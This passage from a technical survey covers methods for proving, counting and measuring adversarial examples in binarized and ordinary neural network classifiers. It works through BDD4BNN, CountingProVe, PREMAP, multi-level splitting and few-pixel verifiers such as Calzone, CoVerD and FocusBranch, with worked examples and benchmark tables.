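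The limit can greatly change how many flips count as safe. For the network with one layer of 100 neurons, a picture of a 0 was safe up to one flip if no adversarial examples were allowed, and up to four if 3% of the pictures could be adversarial.

With eight hours and 128 GB of memory per case, BDD4BNN finished every region of up to four flips in the main tests, 75 of 80 regions at five flips and 48 of 80 at six. Layer width mattered more than the total number of neurons. The network with a single layer of 100 neurons failed on all ten images at six flips, while the one with 180 neurons in four narrower layers took four minutes on average. NPAQ's running time depends on both the width and the depth of the network.

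### Counts with checked proofs

A wrong count is harder to notice than a wrong counterexample, because nobody can check a count by running the network once. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version of ApproxMC for binarized networks whose counts a separate program can check.

Their main change was to stop translating neurons into clauses. That translation can produce millions of variables for a few hundred neurons, and the record of a count must then include every helper variable's value in every listed solution. The new solver stores each neuron as a single rule and tracks how many of its literals are true and how many are undecided. In the nine-pixel example, a "no" requires that at most four pixels be on. When the solver is searching for a "no" and has set four of the lit pixels to "on", the rule forces the other five off. The solver has then found one of the 15 adversarial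 pictures without trying values for those five.

The test set was 960 of NPAQ's robustness formulas. For 125, the region had no adversarial examples, and showing this required a proof. For the other 835, a counterexample was enough. The table shows how many results passed the separate check, with time limits of 500 seconds for the proofs and 5,000 seconds for the counts.

| Question | Formulas | Checked, using clauses | Checked, using neuron rules |
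|---|---|---|---|
| Is the region free of adversarial examples? | 125 | 77 (62%) | 124 (99%) |
| How many adversarial examples are there? | 960 | 41 (4%) | 827 (86%) |

On the 41 counts that both methods completed, the new method was 218 times as fast on average. Counting is still much harder than answering yes or no. The new solver answered each of the 960 yes/no questions within 75 seconds when it didn't produce proofs, but the counter left 92 formulas unfinished after 5,000 seconds. Ganak, an exact counter that works on clauses, finished only 424.

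### What a checked estimate proves

An estimate that depends on random choices can be wrong even if the program runs correctly. Tan and colleagues, whose checker Yang and colleagues extended, divide the guarantee into two parts.

One part is a mathematical proof, written and checked once in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It shows that if the random bits are truly random, the algorithm returns a count within the tolerance with probability at least 1 − δ. The other part is a checker that runs after each count. It receives the same random bits as the counter and builds the same parity constraints. It confirms that each listed solution is real, and uses a verified program to check the proof that no further solutions satisfy those constraints.

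Together, these show that the program ran the algorithm correctly on the given random bits, but not that a particular estimate is within the tolerance. If every run had the full permitted 20% chance of missing the tolerance, about 165 of the 827 checked counts would be off by more than a factor of 1.8. For regions with fewer than about 72 adversarial examples, the program instead lists them all and proves that there are no others, so the checked count is exact.

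The checks also revealed mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that their solver sometimes made wrong inferences from a neuron's rule when the neuron was off, a bug that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing. Tan and colleagues found an error in the handling of parity constraints, a slight bias in the random bits and small flaws in the published analysis of ApproxMC.

Exact counts can have proofs too. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) turns the output of an exact counter into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The counter produces a circuit of "and" and "or" steps that is equivalent to the formula. If the parts of each "and" share no variables, their counts multiply. If the two parts of each "or" can't both be true, their counts add up once each is scaled to cover the same variables. Combining the counts from the bottom up then gives the total, much as in a decision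 diagram. Lean checks both conditions and that the circuit is equivalent to the formula.

With this method, Fichte and Szeider proved that there are about 1.09 × 10²⁰ Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column. The certificates took up nearly eight terabytes. They also tested an older, unverified checker, which gave a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates.

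They applied count-catcher to combinatorial problems and competition formulas, not neural networks. Nothing in the method prevents its use on networks, but it counts the settings of all variables, including helper variables. That count would equal the number of adversarial examples only if each input fixed the value of every helper variable. An exact counter would also have to finish first, and Ganak's 424 out of 960 suggests that it often would not.

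### Small networks and changed weights

Much other recent work on binarized networks checks whether adversarial examples exist but doesn't count them. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) uses integer programs. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses hardware designed to minimize functions of on/off variables. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* uses software that imitates such hardware.

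*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) describes an easy special case, in which the attacker covers part of an image with a patch of a single colour. The network's output stays constant over ranges of colours and changes only between them, and a program can check all the ranges in polynomial time. Adding up the lengths of the ranges where the label is wrong would also give the adversarial fraction. This works only because the attacker chooses a single number, the colour.

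For scattered flips, exact and approximate counts have so far been limited to networks with a few hundred neurons. Yang and colleagues describe the networks that earlier logic-based methods could handle as toy-sized, and they tested their own method on the same benchmark. Apart from a few that are smaller and less accurate, the networks whose adversarial inputs are counted in this section label 71% to 88% of black-and-white digits correctly. The networks that Le and Cao trained on ordinary MNIST images reached 99.4% accuracy.

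A count for a binarized network also says little about a network with ordinary weights, even if one is a rounded version of the other. Take the four-pixel classifier with margin

2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.4,

and let each pixel be 0 or 1. If we keep only the signs of the weights, the margin becomes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 0.4. Both versions answer "yes" for the picture (1, 0, 1, 0), and both still do after any single flip. Of the 11 pictures within two flips, 2 are adversarial for the original and 6 for the binarized version. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that the problem affects real networks as well: a property that holds for a network with ordinary weights can fail after quantization. Anyone who wants to know the adversarial fraction of an ordinary network has to measure it on that network.

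## From 2019: counting or measuring the misclassified region of ordinary networks

An ordinary network accepts pixel values on a continuous scale, so a region that contains one adversarial example usually contains infinitely many. To quantify them, we can either restrict each pixel to finitely many values and count the images in the region that the network mislabels, or measure the share of the region's volume that it mislabels.

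### Grid points and volume

A coarse grid can give a very different answer from the volume. The four-pixel classifier with margin

2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.4

answers "yes" for the picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5). The table shows its adversarial fraction when every pixel can move by up to 0.1.

| Values each pixel can take | Inputs in the region | Adversarial inputs | Adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
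| 3 (steps of 0.1) | 81 | 5 | 6.2% |
| 21 (steps of 0.01) | 194,481 | 4,255 | 2.2% |
| any | infinitely many | infinitely many | 1.7% |

The adversarial inputs all lie near one corner of the region, and a coarse grid has a large share of its points on corners and edges.

A misclassified volume of zero certifies that a continuous network has no adversarial examples around the input, because if the margin is below zero at one point, it is also below zero at all nearby points, and these fill some volume. A count of zero on a grid covers only the grid points, which is enough for images if the grid includes every brightness level that a file can store.

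*The #DNN-Verification Problem*, a 2023 paper by Marzari, Corsi, Cicalese and Farinelli, counts points on a grid. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues instead measure the share of the volume, for networks that steer robots.

### Random samples

The simplest estimate is the share of inputs drawn at random from the region that the network mislabels. This works for any network and any number of pixels.

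If a fraction p of the region is adversarial, the chance that none of n random samples is adversarial is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n clean samples give 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For the four-pixel classifier, 1.7% of the region is adversarial, but 100 random inputs would still all be clean 17% of the time.

If ten billion random samples are all classified correctly, the upper limit on the misclassified fraction falls to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the region around a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255 can contain 10³⁷⁸⁰ stored images, so up to about 10³⁷⁷⁰ of them could still be adversarial examples.

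Even when the samples include errors, estimating a small fraction p accurately takes a large number of samples. A standard error of 10% of p requires about 100/p samples, which is 10¹⁴ if p is 10⁻¹².

### Reaching rare errors in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reached much smaller fractions with multi-level splitting, a method that replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. If m is the margin of a random input and t₁ > t₂ > … > 0 are falling thresholds, then

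P(m ≤ 0) = P(m ≤ t₁) · P(m ≤ t₂ | m ≤ t₁) · … · P(m ≤ 0 | m ≤ t_last).

The program draws 10,000 random inputs and sets t₁ so that a tenth of them have a margin below it. It keeps that tenth and copies those inputs at random until there are 10,000 again. Then it moves each copy through up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above t₁. The copies spread out over the part of the region where the margin is below t₁, and the program uses them to set t₂.

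Each stage before the last divides the estimate by ten. If the threshold reaches zero at the seventh stage and 30% of the inputs there are adversarial, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷. Each stage takes about ten million runs of the network, so estimating a fraction of 10⁻¹² takes roughly 120 million runs instead of 10¹⁴.

If the region has no adversarial examples, the threshold never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the program and return zero when the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum. Unlike the 3/n rule, this zero comes with no stated confidence. The 3/n rule requires independent samples, but the copies descend from one another and can gather in a wide area where the margin is small but positive, missing a narrow area elsewhere that contains adversarial examples. A result above zero is safer in one respect, because the program has found an adversarial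 example that anyone can check.

They tested the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Multi-level splitting found a violation for each of the 172 and returned zero for the other 328, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the violations.

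Webb and colleagues also applied the method to image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two layers of 256 neurons, and to one for CIFAR-100 with about two million weights. Its estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find. Each CIFAR-100 estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

They also tracked an MNIST network as it trained for provable robustness up to ε = 0.1. The typical adversarial fraction at ε = 0.2 fell. At ε = 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data, so training for small changes did not reliably protect against larger ones. In this experiment, the program treated any fraction below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ as zero. An MNIST region at ε = 0.1 can contain up to 10¹³³⁹ stored images, so a region whose fraction was treated as zero could still contain 10¹²³⁰ adversarial examples.

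*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) approaches rare errors differently, by searching for the most probable misclassified points. Finding each one requires solving a mixed-integer program, and even an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons has a huge number of such points.

### Exact counts by splitting the region

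*The #DNN-Verification Problem* gets an exact count by running an ordinary verifier once or twice on each box of inputs. The first call checks whether the box contains any error. If it doesn't, the count for that box is zero. Otherwise, the second call checks whether the box contains any correct input. If it doesn't, every point in the box is an error. If the box contains both, the program cuts it in half and repeats the procedure on each half.

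A region without adversarial examples therefore needs only the first call to the verifier, which is the usual robustness check. That call already certifies that the count is zero, so counting adds work only for regions known to be unsafe.

The paper's example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, where a negative output counts as an error. At the point (1, 0), the hidden neurons receive 5 and −1, the ReLUs turn these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. The square of possible inputs therefore contains an error. It also contains correct points, so the program cuts it into boxes and keeps cutting until no box contains both. With steps of 0.01, each input can take 101 values, so the grid has 10,201 points. The program finds errors at 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

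Without a grid, the cutting may never end. Consider the earlier two-neuron network with a smaller constant,

1.8 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose we keep halving the range of x₁ towards the right-hand edge. After five cuts, everything with x₁ up to 0.75 is safe and everything with x₁ above 0.9375 is misclassified. The adversarial fraction is then between 3.1% and 12.5%. More cuts narrow this range, but part of the boundary is diagonal, and no finite set of boxes fits it exactly.

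An incomplete verifier can also make the count too high, because boxes it fails to prove safe may be counted as errors.

Exact counting took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours for networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it didn't finish in 24 hours. This kind of splitting is far from feasible for images, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image just once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

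### Why counting is harder than finding

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* also proves that counting errors on a grid is #P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in #P.

The proof uses the translation from 3-SAT formulas that Katz and colleagues built for Reluplex. Each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula becomes exactly one input with the forbidden output, so the number of satisfying assignments equals the number of such inputs. This again requires every input value to be exactly 0 or 1.

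Computer scientists think #P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones because knowing the number of solutions settles whether one exists, while finding one solution gives little information about how many there are. For example, if every clause in a formula has only two literals, a computer can quickly find a solution or show that none exists, but counting the solutions is #P-complete. A fast counting algorithm would also solve problems that seem to lie beyond NP, such as deciding whether one player has a choice that works against every reply.

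Measuring volume is also hard, even for a linear classifier. The misclassified region is a box cut by one flat boundary, and computing its exact volume is #P-hard when there are many pixels. We could calculate the volume by hand above only because there were four pixels. Verifying a linear classifier, by contrast, takes a single gradient step.

### CountingProVe

CountingProVe, the approximate method in the same paper, follows one random path through the boxes instead of exploring all of them. It samples errors in the current box, cuts the box so that about half of the sampled errors fall on each side, and flips a coin to choose which side to keep. After s cuts, it counts the errors in the remaining box and multiplies by 2ˢ.

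An uneven cut does not bias the result. If a box has 1,000 errors and a cut puts 700 on one side and 300 on the other, doubling one side's count gives 1,400 or 600, which average 1,000.

To get a lower bound, the program also multiplies each estimate by 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number. The average estimate is then 2^(−β) times the true count. By Markov's inequality, a single estimate exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^(−β). The program makes t independent estimates and returns the smallest, which is too high only if all of them are. The bound therefore holds with probability at least

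1 − 2^(−βt).

With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the confidence in the lower bound is 99.2%. To get an upper bound on the errors, the program computes a lower bound on the correct inputs in the same way and subtracts it from the total number of inputs. The paper gives the whole interval the same 99.2% confidence, but each bound can fail up to 0.8% of the time, so the proof guarantees only 98.4% for both together.

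The guarantee covers whether the bounds are correct, but not how tight they are. For a network with a true error share of 55.22%, β = 1.5 and t = 5 gave the interval 19.4–84.4% in 32 seconds. Most of the width comes from the factor 2^(−1.5) = 0.35, which reduces 55.22% to 19.5%.

The table compares the two methods on some of the networks. The last two rows show aircraft networks from the Reluplex tests, and the other networks have two layers of 32 neurons. Each share is the percentage of inputs that violate a safety property.

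| Inputs | Exact share | Exact counting time | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78 | 234 min | 19.7–22.6 | 42 min |
| 2 | 55.22 | 196 min | 54.13–57.5 | 34 min |
| 5 | unfinished | 24 h | 48.59–52.22 | 124 min |
| 10 | unfinished | 24 h | 74.25–77.23 | 300 min |
| 5 (aircraft 2.1) | unfinished | 24 h | 0.45–5.01 | 246 min |
| 5 (aircraft 2.7) | unfinished | 24 h | 2.35–5.22 | 240 min |

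None of these networks classifies images. In the aircraft results, the intervals were about 65 percentage points wide when the grid's step size was set to one decimal digit and 2.8 points wide when it was set to three.

Plain sampling does much better than CountingProVe on the first aircraft network. In later work by the same group, testing one million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimated violation rate of 0.75%. The 99% margin of error for that many samples is about 0.02 percentage points, while CountingProVe's interval was 4.6 points wide after four hours. Both guarantees are statistical, so CountingProVe offers no more certainty here.

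CountingProVe is also a poor way to show that there are no errors. Even when there are none, the factor 2^(−0.02) usually leaves an upper bound of at least 1.4%. For one aircraft network, it took 245 minutes to return the interval 0–2.54%, while the verifier α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that the network had no violations.

### Listing the safe boxes

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) lists the safe parts of a region as separate boxes, because the fraction of inputs that are misclassified doesn't show where the errors are. Its program, ε-ProVe, runs the network on 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all the outputs are correct, it adds the box to the list, and if all are wrong, it marks the box as unsafe. It halves mixed boxes until they reach a minimum size.

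A box on the list can still contain errors. With the settings used in the experiments, at most 0.5% of each listed box is unsafe, with 99.9% confidence for the whole list. The calculation is the same as for the 3/n rule, with more samples to allow for thousands of boxes.

On a two-input network, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to list 335 boxes covering 78.5% of the region, while an exact count took 234 minutes and gave 79.1%. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, the most in the main results, ε-ProVe took 61 seconds to list 545 boxes covering 64.7%, while plain sampling gave 67.6%.

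Marzari and colleagues also prove that the list covers a certain share of the truly safe inputs. If the safe part consists of boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest box that the program considers, and the network has d inputs, the guaranteed share is

((k − 2)/k)ᵈ.

For k = 10 this is 64% with two inputs, but only about 10⁻⁷⁶ with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

The earlier tool ProVe computes interval bounds for each box instead of sampling, so it can prove that a box is safe. It overestimates the unsafe share because the bounds are loose. Corsi and colleagues applied it to thousands of small control networks and found that errors were often concentrated in small parts of the input space, where ordinary testing was unlikely to find them.

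### Adding up the linear pieces

Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, where no neuron switches on or off, the misclassified part has flat sides, so we can measure it without cutting it into boxes. For the two-neuron margin with the constant 1.8, the square has four pieces:

| Triangle | Margin | Misclassified where | Misclassified area |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1.8 − 2x₁ | x₁ > 0.9 | 0.19 |
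| top | 1.8 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ > 1.8 | 0.01 |
| bottom | 1.8 − x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 1.8 | 0.01 |
| left | 1.8 | nowhere | 0 |

The misclassified area is 0.21, and the square has area 4, so the adversarial fraction is exactly 5.25%.

The obstacle is the number of pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an algorithm that lists them all, with a running time that grows roughly as

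n^((ℓ − 1)d)

for a network with ℓ layers of width n and d inputs. Two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons give 100⁴, or 100 million. With 784 inputs, the formula gives 10³¹³⁶, far more than the 2²⁰⁰ on/off patterns that 200 neurons can have.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, change the network to reduce the number of patterns. They divide each layer's neurons into groups. The layer amplifies the first group whose values are all positive, sets the first group whose values are all negative to zero, and leaves the other groups unchanged. A layer of ten neurons in five groups then has 31 patterns instead of 1,024. In tests on MNIST, they report a slight loss of accuracy. The design can't help with a ReLU network that is already trained.

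*Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* (Munakata, Urban and colleagues, 2022) keeps ordinary ReLU image classifiers but reduces the number of inputs by letting the attacker control only a few settings, such as the brightness of the image and the strength of a patch. Extra layers in front of the classifier turn these settings into an image, so the program only has to explore the space of settings. It starts in the piece that contains the original image, flips one neuron at a time to find neighbouring pieces, and checks the labels in each piece with a linear program.

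The classifiers had 100 to 14,824 neurons, and each run had a two-hour limit. A full search produces the safe and misclassified pieces, and adding up their sizes would give the adversarial fraction for those settings. But the median running time grew exponentially with the number of neurons, even when the program followed only the outer boundary of the safe area. Munakata and colleagues conclude that the method can't yet handle practical networks such as VGG16.

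Listing pieces is still useful for control systems with few inputs. *Hyperlyve* (2026) lists them in parallel to prove that such systems are stable. It notes that just counting the pieces is #P-complete, even for a network with one hidden layer.

### Enclosing the misclassified region

Verifiers use bounds to avoid most of the linear pieces, and preimage approximation does the same for measurement. The preimage of a label is the set of all inputs that receive it. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) computes a set that lies inside the preimage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, also compute a set that contains the whole preimage. For the correct label, the inner set gives an upper bound on the adversarial fraction, and the outer set gives a lower bound.

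For example, the usual linear bounds put the two-neuron network's margin between −0.2 − x₁ and 1.8 − 2x₁. The lower bound is positive when x₁ is below −0.2, which proves that 40% of the square is safe. The upper bound is negative when x₁ is above 0.9, which proves that 5% is misclassified. So the adversarial fraction is between 5% and 60%.

PREMAP then splits the region and computes new bounds for each piece. If we split on whether the first neuron is on, the area proved safe grows from 40% to 76% of the square, so the upper limit on the adversarial fraction falls to 24%. Splitting on the second neuron as well gives the exact fraction, 5.25%. The program can stop at any point and still have valid bounds.

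An ordinary verifier adjusts its bounds to raise the lowest margin. PREMAP adjusts them to increase the volume it can prove safe, because the worst point gives little information about the rest of the region. It uses random samples to decide which part to split next. If the first bounds are positive throughout the region, the adversarial fraction is zero and PREMAP, like an ordinary verifier, does not need to split.

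Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, extended PREMAP from fully connected networks to convolutional image classifiers, which have many more neurons to split. Their version, PREMAP2, uses tighter bounds and chooses more carefully which neurons to split. It was at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks. For attacks that cover part of an image with a patch, it finished about three times as many of the harder cases within the time limit.

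The resulting sets are proven, but PREMAP2 estimates their volume from random samples. Each set is a collection of flat-sided pieces, and the method can give confidence intervals for the volume estimate. Plain sampling can estimate the adversarial fraction with less work, but the preimage method also identifies particular inputs as safe. Any image inside the proven set has a certificate, even when other images in the same region are adversarial.

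## From 2023: proving robustness to every change of a few pixels

Measuring volume doesn't help when an attacker can change only a few pixels, because the set of images the attacker can produce has zero volume. For example, the images that differ from the original only in two particular pixels form a flat sheet, which has no volume in a 784-dimensional space. But there are only finitely many ways to choose the pixels, so a program can try to cover every choice.

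In this ℓ0 setting, the attacker picks a limited number of pixels and gives them any values. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) introduced the most extreme version, in which the attacker changes only one pixel. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) describes how an evolutionary algorithm improves guesses at the pixel's position and new colour, using only the classifier's outputs. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), the attack succeeded on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of images for three CIFAR-10 networks, and on 16% of ImageNet images for AlexNet, an older network.

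A proof that a classifier is robust to changes in any five pixels of a 28 × 28 image has to cover about 2.4 × 10¹² choices of pixels, each with about 10¹² combinations of new 8-bit values.

Once we fix the five pixels, each can range from black to full brightness while the rest of the image stays the same. Linear bounds can handle such a region, so one proof covers every combination of values. But checking every choice of five pixels would take 77 years at a thousand proofs per second. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, call this approach infeasible for more than two pixels. A single range per pixel can't cover all the choices either, because any pixel might be among the five. Every pixel would need its full range, and the region would contain every possible image.

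### Many choices in one proof

If the label stays the same whatever values 50 pixels take, it also stays the same when only five of those 50 change. A proof for a large set of pixels therefore covers every smaller set inside it. A covering design is a collection of large sets, all the same size, such that every small set of a given size lies inside at least one of them.

Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, give an example with four pixels, which have six pairs. Three triples cover them all:

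| Triple | Pairs inside it |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1–2, 1–4, 2–4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 |

If the network is safe on all three triples, it is safe for every change of two pixels. Two triples would not be enough, because any two share a pair and so cover only five of the six pairs.

The saving is much larger for a real image. To cover every choice of five pixels out of 784, a design needs at least this many sets:

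| Pixels in each set | Choices of five inside it | Sets needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 75 million | 32,369 |
| 200 | 2.5 billion | 962 |

Actual designs need more sets because the sets overlap. Larger sets are also harder to prove safe, because letting more pixels vary at once loosens the bounds.

### Calzone and CoVerD

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built the first sound and complete verifier for this setting, Calzone, in 2023. It first samples sets of different sizes and records how often the bounds prove them safe and how long each attempt takes. It uses these figures to work out which set sizes should give the shortest total time. It then covers the image with sets of the chosen size and tries to prove each one safe. If a set fails, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones and tries again. If a set of only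 five pixels fails, Calzone uses a mixed-integer program to determine whether it is safe.

Each failure adds several checks. If the triple 2, 3, 4 fails in the example above, the program has to check the pairs 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4. That makes six checks in total, as many as checking every pair directly. Two of the three extra checks are redundant, because the other triples have already covered 2–3 and 2–4.

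*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents CoVerD, a program that starts from better coverings. Some of the most efficient designs come from geometry and exist only for certain numbers of pixels. With seven pixels, for example, seven triples cover each of the 21 pairs exactly once. We can adapt this design to an image with six pixels by deleting the seventh. Three triples then shrink to pairs and the other four stay triples, so the sets have different sizes. CoVerD compares many such coverings by predicting the sizes of their sets, and builds only the one with the shortest predicted verification time. This cut the average verification time by a factor of up to 5.1.

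### Bounds that count the changes

Calzone and CoVerD let every pixel in a set change at once, even though the attacker can change only a few of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed this source of error. Take the four-pixel classifier from before with a larger constant,

2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ + 2.1,

and the picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5), which has a margin of 3.0. Each pixel can range from 0 to 1. The most that pixels 1 to 4 can each lower the margin is 1.2, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.0. If all four change, the margin can fall by 3.9, to −0.9. If only two can change, it falls by at most 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4, which leaves 0.6. The picture is therefore safe for any change of two pixels.

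The rule is to add up only the t largest drops, where t is the number of pixels the attacker can change. Earlier work had used it for greyscale images with values from 0 to 1, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to colour images and other ranges. They also proved that the rule is exact for the region's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the region. The hull includes images that the attacker can't produce, such as, with t = 2, the image in which ten pixels have each moved a fifth of the way to black.

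In the hull, these fractions add up to at most t, and no fraction exceeds 1. Dropping the second condition hardly changes the volume when there are many pixels, but it makes the bounds much worse because a single pixel's fraction can then be as large as t. For three changes to the classifier above, the possible drop would be 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 instead of 3.4. In tests with more than four changed pixels, the bounds without the second condition were even weaker than those that let every pixel in a set change freely.

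Even the exact rule is not enough without a covering, because the bounds for the network's ReLUs are still loose. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried the rule on whole images with one changed pixel. Calzone had already determined which images were robust. The rule proved robustness for 94 of the 97 robust images for a fully connected MNIST network, but for none of the 61 for a CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 70 of 100 images correctly, and 61 of those 70 had no one-pixel adversarial example.

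Inside CoVerD, the new bounds work much better. They prove larger sets safe, so the program needs fewer sets. On CoVerD's hardest tests, they made the program 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, depending on the network.

### FocusBranch

With these bounds, CoVerD still considers only changes entirely inside one set of pixels. FocusBranch, by Deng and colleagues, also allows a limited number of changes outside the set. Each of its cases consists of a "focus set" of pixels and a level l. If the attacker can change t pixels, at most t − l of them may be outside the focus set.

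For example, one case might cover changes to pixel 17 together with up to four other pixels anywhere in the image. A single proof then covers 15.5 billion choices of five pixels. The 784 such cases, one for each pixel, together cover every choice.

The bound for a case adds up the l largest drops inside the focus set, then the t − l largest among all the remaining pixels. In the four-pixel classifier, suppose two pixels can change and at most one may be outside the focus set {x₂}. The margin can then fall by 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, compared with 2.4 when any two pixels can change.

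If a case with one pixel fails, FocusBranch adds a second pixel to the focus set and raises the level to 2. It needs to check a pair only if both of its pixels have failed on their own. Suppose the bounds prove 700 of the 784 single-pixel cases safe. The other 84 pixels form 3,486 pairs, and FocusBranch can skip the remaining 303,450. It continues the same way with triples and larger sets, and a mixed-integer program settles any set of t pixels that still fails.

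FocusBranch can also start with large focus sets at a higher level and split them with covering designs. At the highest level, l = t, every change has to be inside the focus set, as in CoVerD with the newer bounds. For each image, FocusBranch samples cases at all levels and starts at the level with the shortest predicted time. In a test on one network, it proved 61 of 70 images safe, compared with 49 when it could only add pixels and 56 when it could only use covering designs.

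### Results for three to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. The next table covers the 11 they tested with up to six changed pixels, using 100 images per network. "Best earlier method" is CoVerD with the bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen.

| Pixels changed | Ways to choose them | Candidates | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by best earlier method |
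|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 million | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 15.6 billion | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 2.4 trillion | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 316 trillion | 646 | 367 | 131 |

A candidate is an image that the network labels correctly and for which nobody has found an adversarial example within the stated number of pixels. To rule out vulnerable images in advance, Deng and colleagues ran σ-zero, an attack by Cinà, Villani and colleagues designed to change few values. They also excluded any image for which a verifier had found a counterexample.

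The five-pixel results divide as follows:

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 6 | 5 |
| Datasets | MNIST | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
| Neurons per network | 384–1,536 | 3,604–4,504 |
| Images tested | 600 | 500 |
| Candidates | 421 | 319 |
| Proved by FocusBranch | 367 (87.2%) | 274 (85.9%) |
| Average time per proof | 75 seconds | 151 seconds |
| Proved by best earlier method | 179 (42.5%) | 196 (61.4%) |

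The percentages are shares of the candidates, so they are higher than certified accuracy. Over all tested images, FocusBranch's certified accuracy averages 61% for the fully connected networks and 55% for the convolutional ones. The candidates give upper bounds of 70% and 64% on robust accuracy. The average times exclude images that the program did not settle within the 30-minute limit.

Five of the six fully connected networks were trained specifically to resist few-pixel changes, which makes proofs easier. For the sixth, FocusBranch proved 47 of 68 candidates and the earlier method proved nine.

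FocusBranch also gains from checking many cases at once on graphics processors, which the earlier method can't do. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the tests, mostly with five and six pixels, with all parallel work switched off. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still proved 292 images robust, against 197 for the earlier method. On convolutional networks it proved 140 and the earlier method 155, so FocusBranch's lead on convolutional networks in the main results comes mainly from parallel computing. Small differences in these tests are unreliable. When they repeated one test with the same settings, FocusBranch went from 15 proofs to 18 and the earlier method from 18 to 12.

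Convolutional networks benefit less from the new kind of case because many of their neurons respond to only a small patch of the image. A few changes outside the focus set can affect most of the pixels in that patch, so the bound is hardly tighter than before. FocusBranch almost always starts at the highest level for these networks, where it works like the earlier method.

Deng and colleagues tested the other two networks on ten images each, with three changed pixels. With an hour per image, FocusBranch proved robustness for eight of nine candidates on an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons. It proved robustness for four of five on a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons. Changing three colour pixels changes nine values, which makes the bounds looser.

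They left the existing tool auto_LiRPA out of the comparison because it reported some images with known adversarial examples as safe. Its method is sound, but the software assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, and some of the networks use inputs on a different scale.

### Every choice of pixels, but no count

FocusBranch returns either a proof or an adversarial example. A proof for five pixels shows that no image with five or fewer changed pixels is adversarial, including the roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ stored images with exactly five changed pixels. If the program finds an adversarial example, it stops without counting any others.

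BDD4BNN's decision diagrams can count the adversarial examples within a few flips because each pixel in a black-and-white image has only one other value. Calzone and its successors bound all the values at once, and a failed bound doesn't show how many of them are adversarial. FocusBranch settles most images without examining any particular set of values, since only 7.4% of its proofs used the mixed-integer program.

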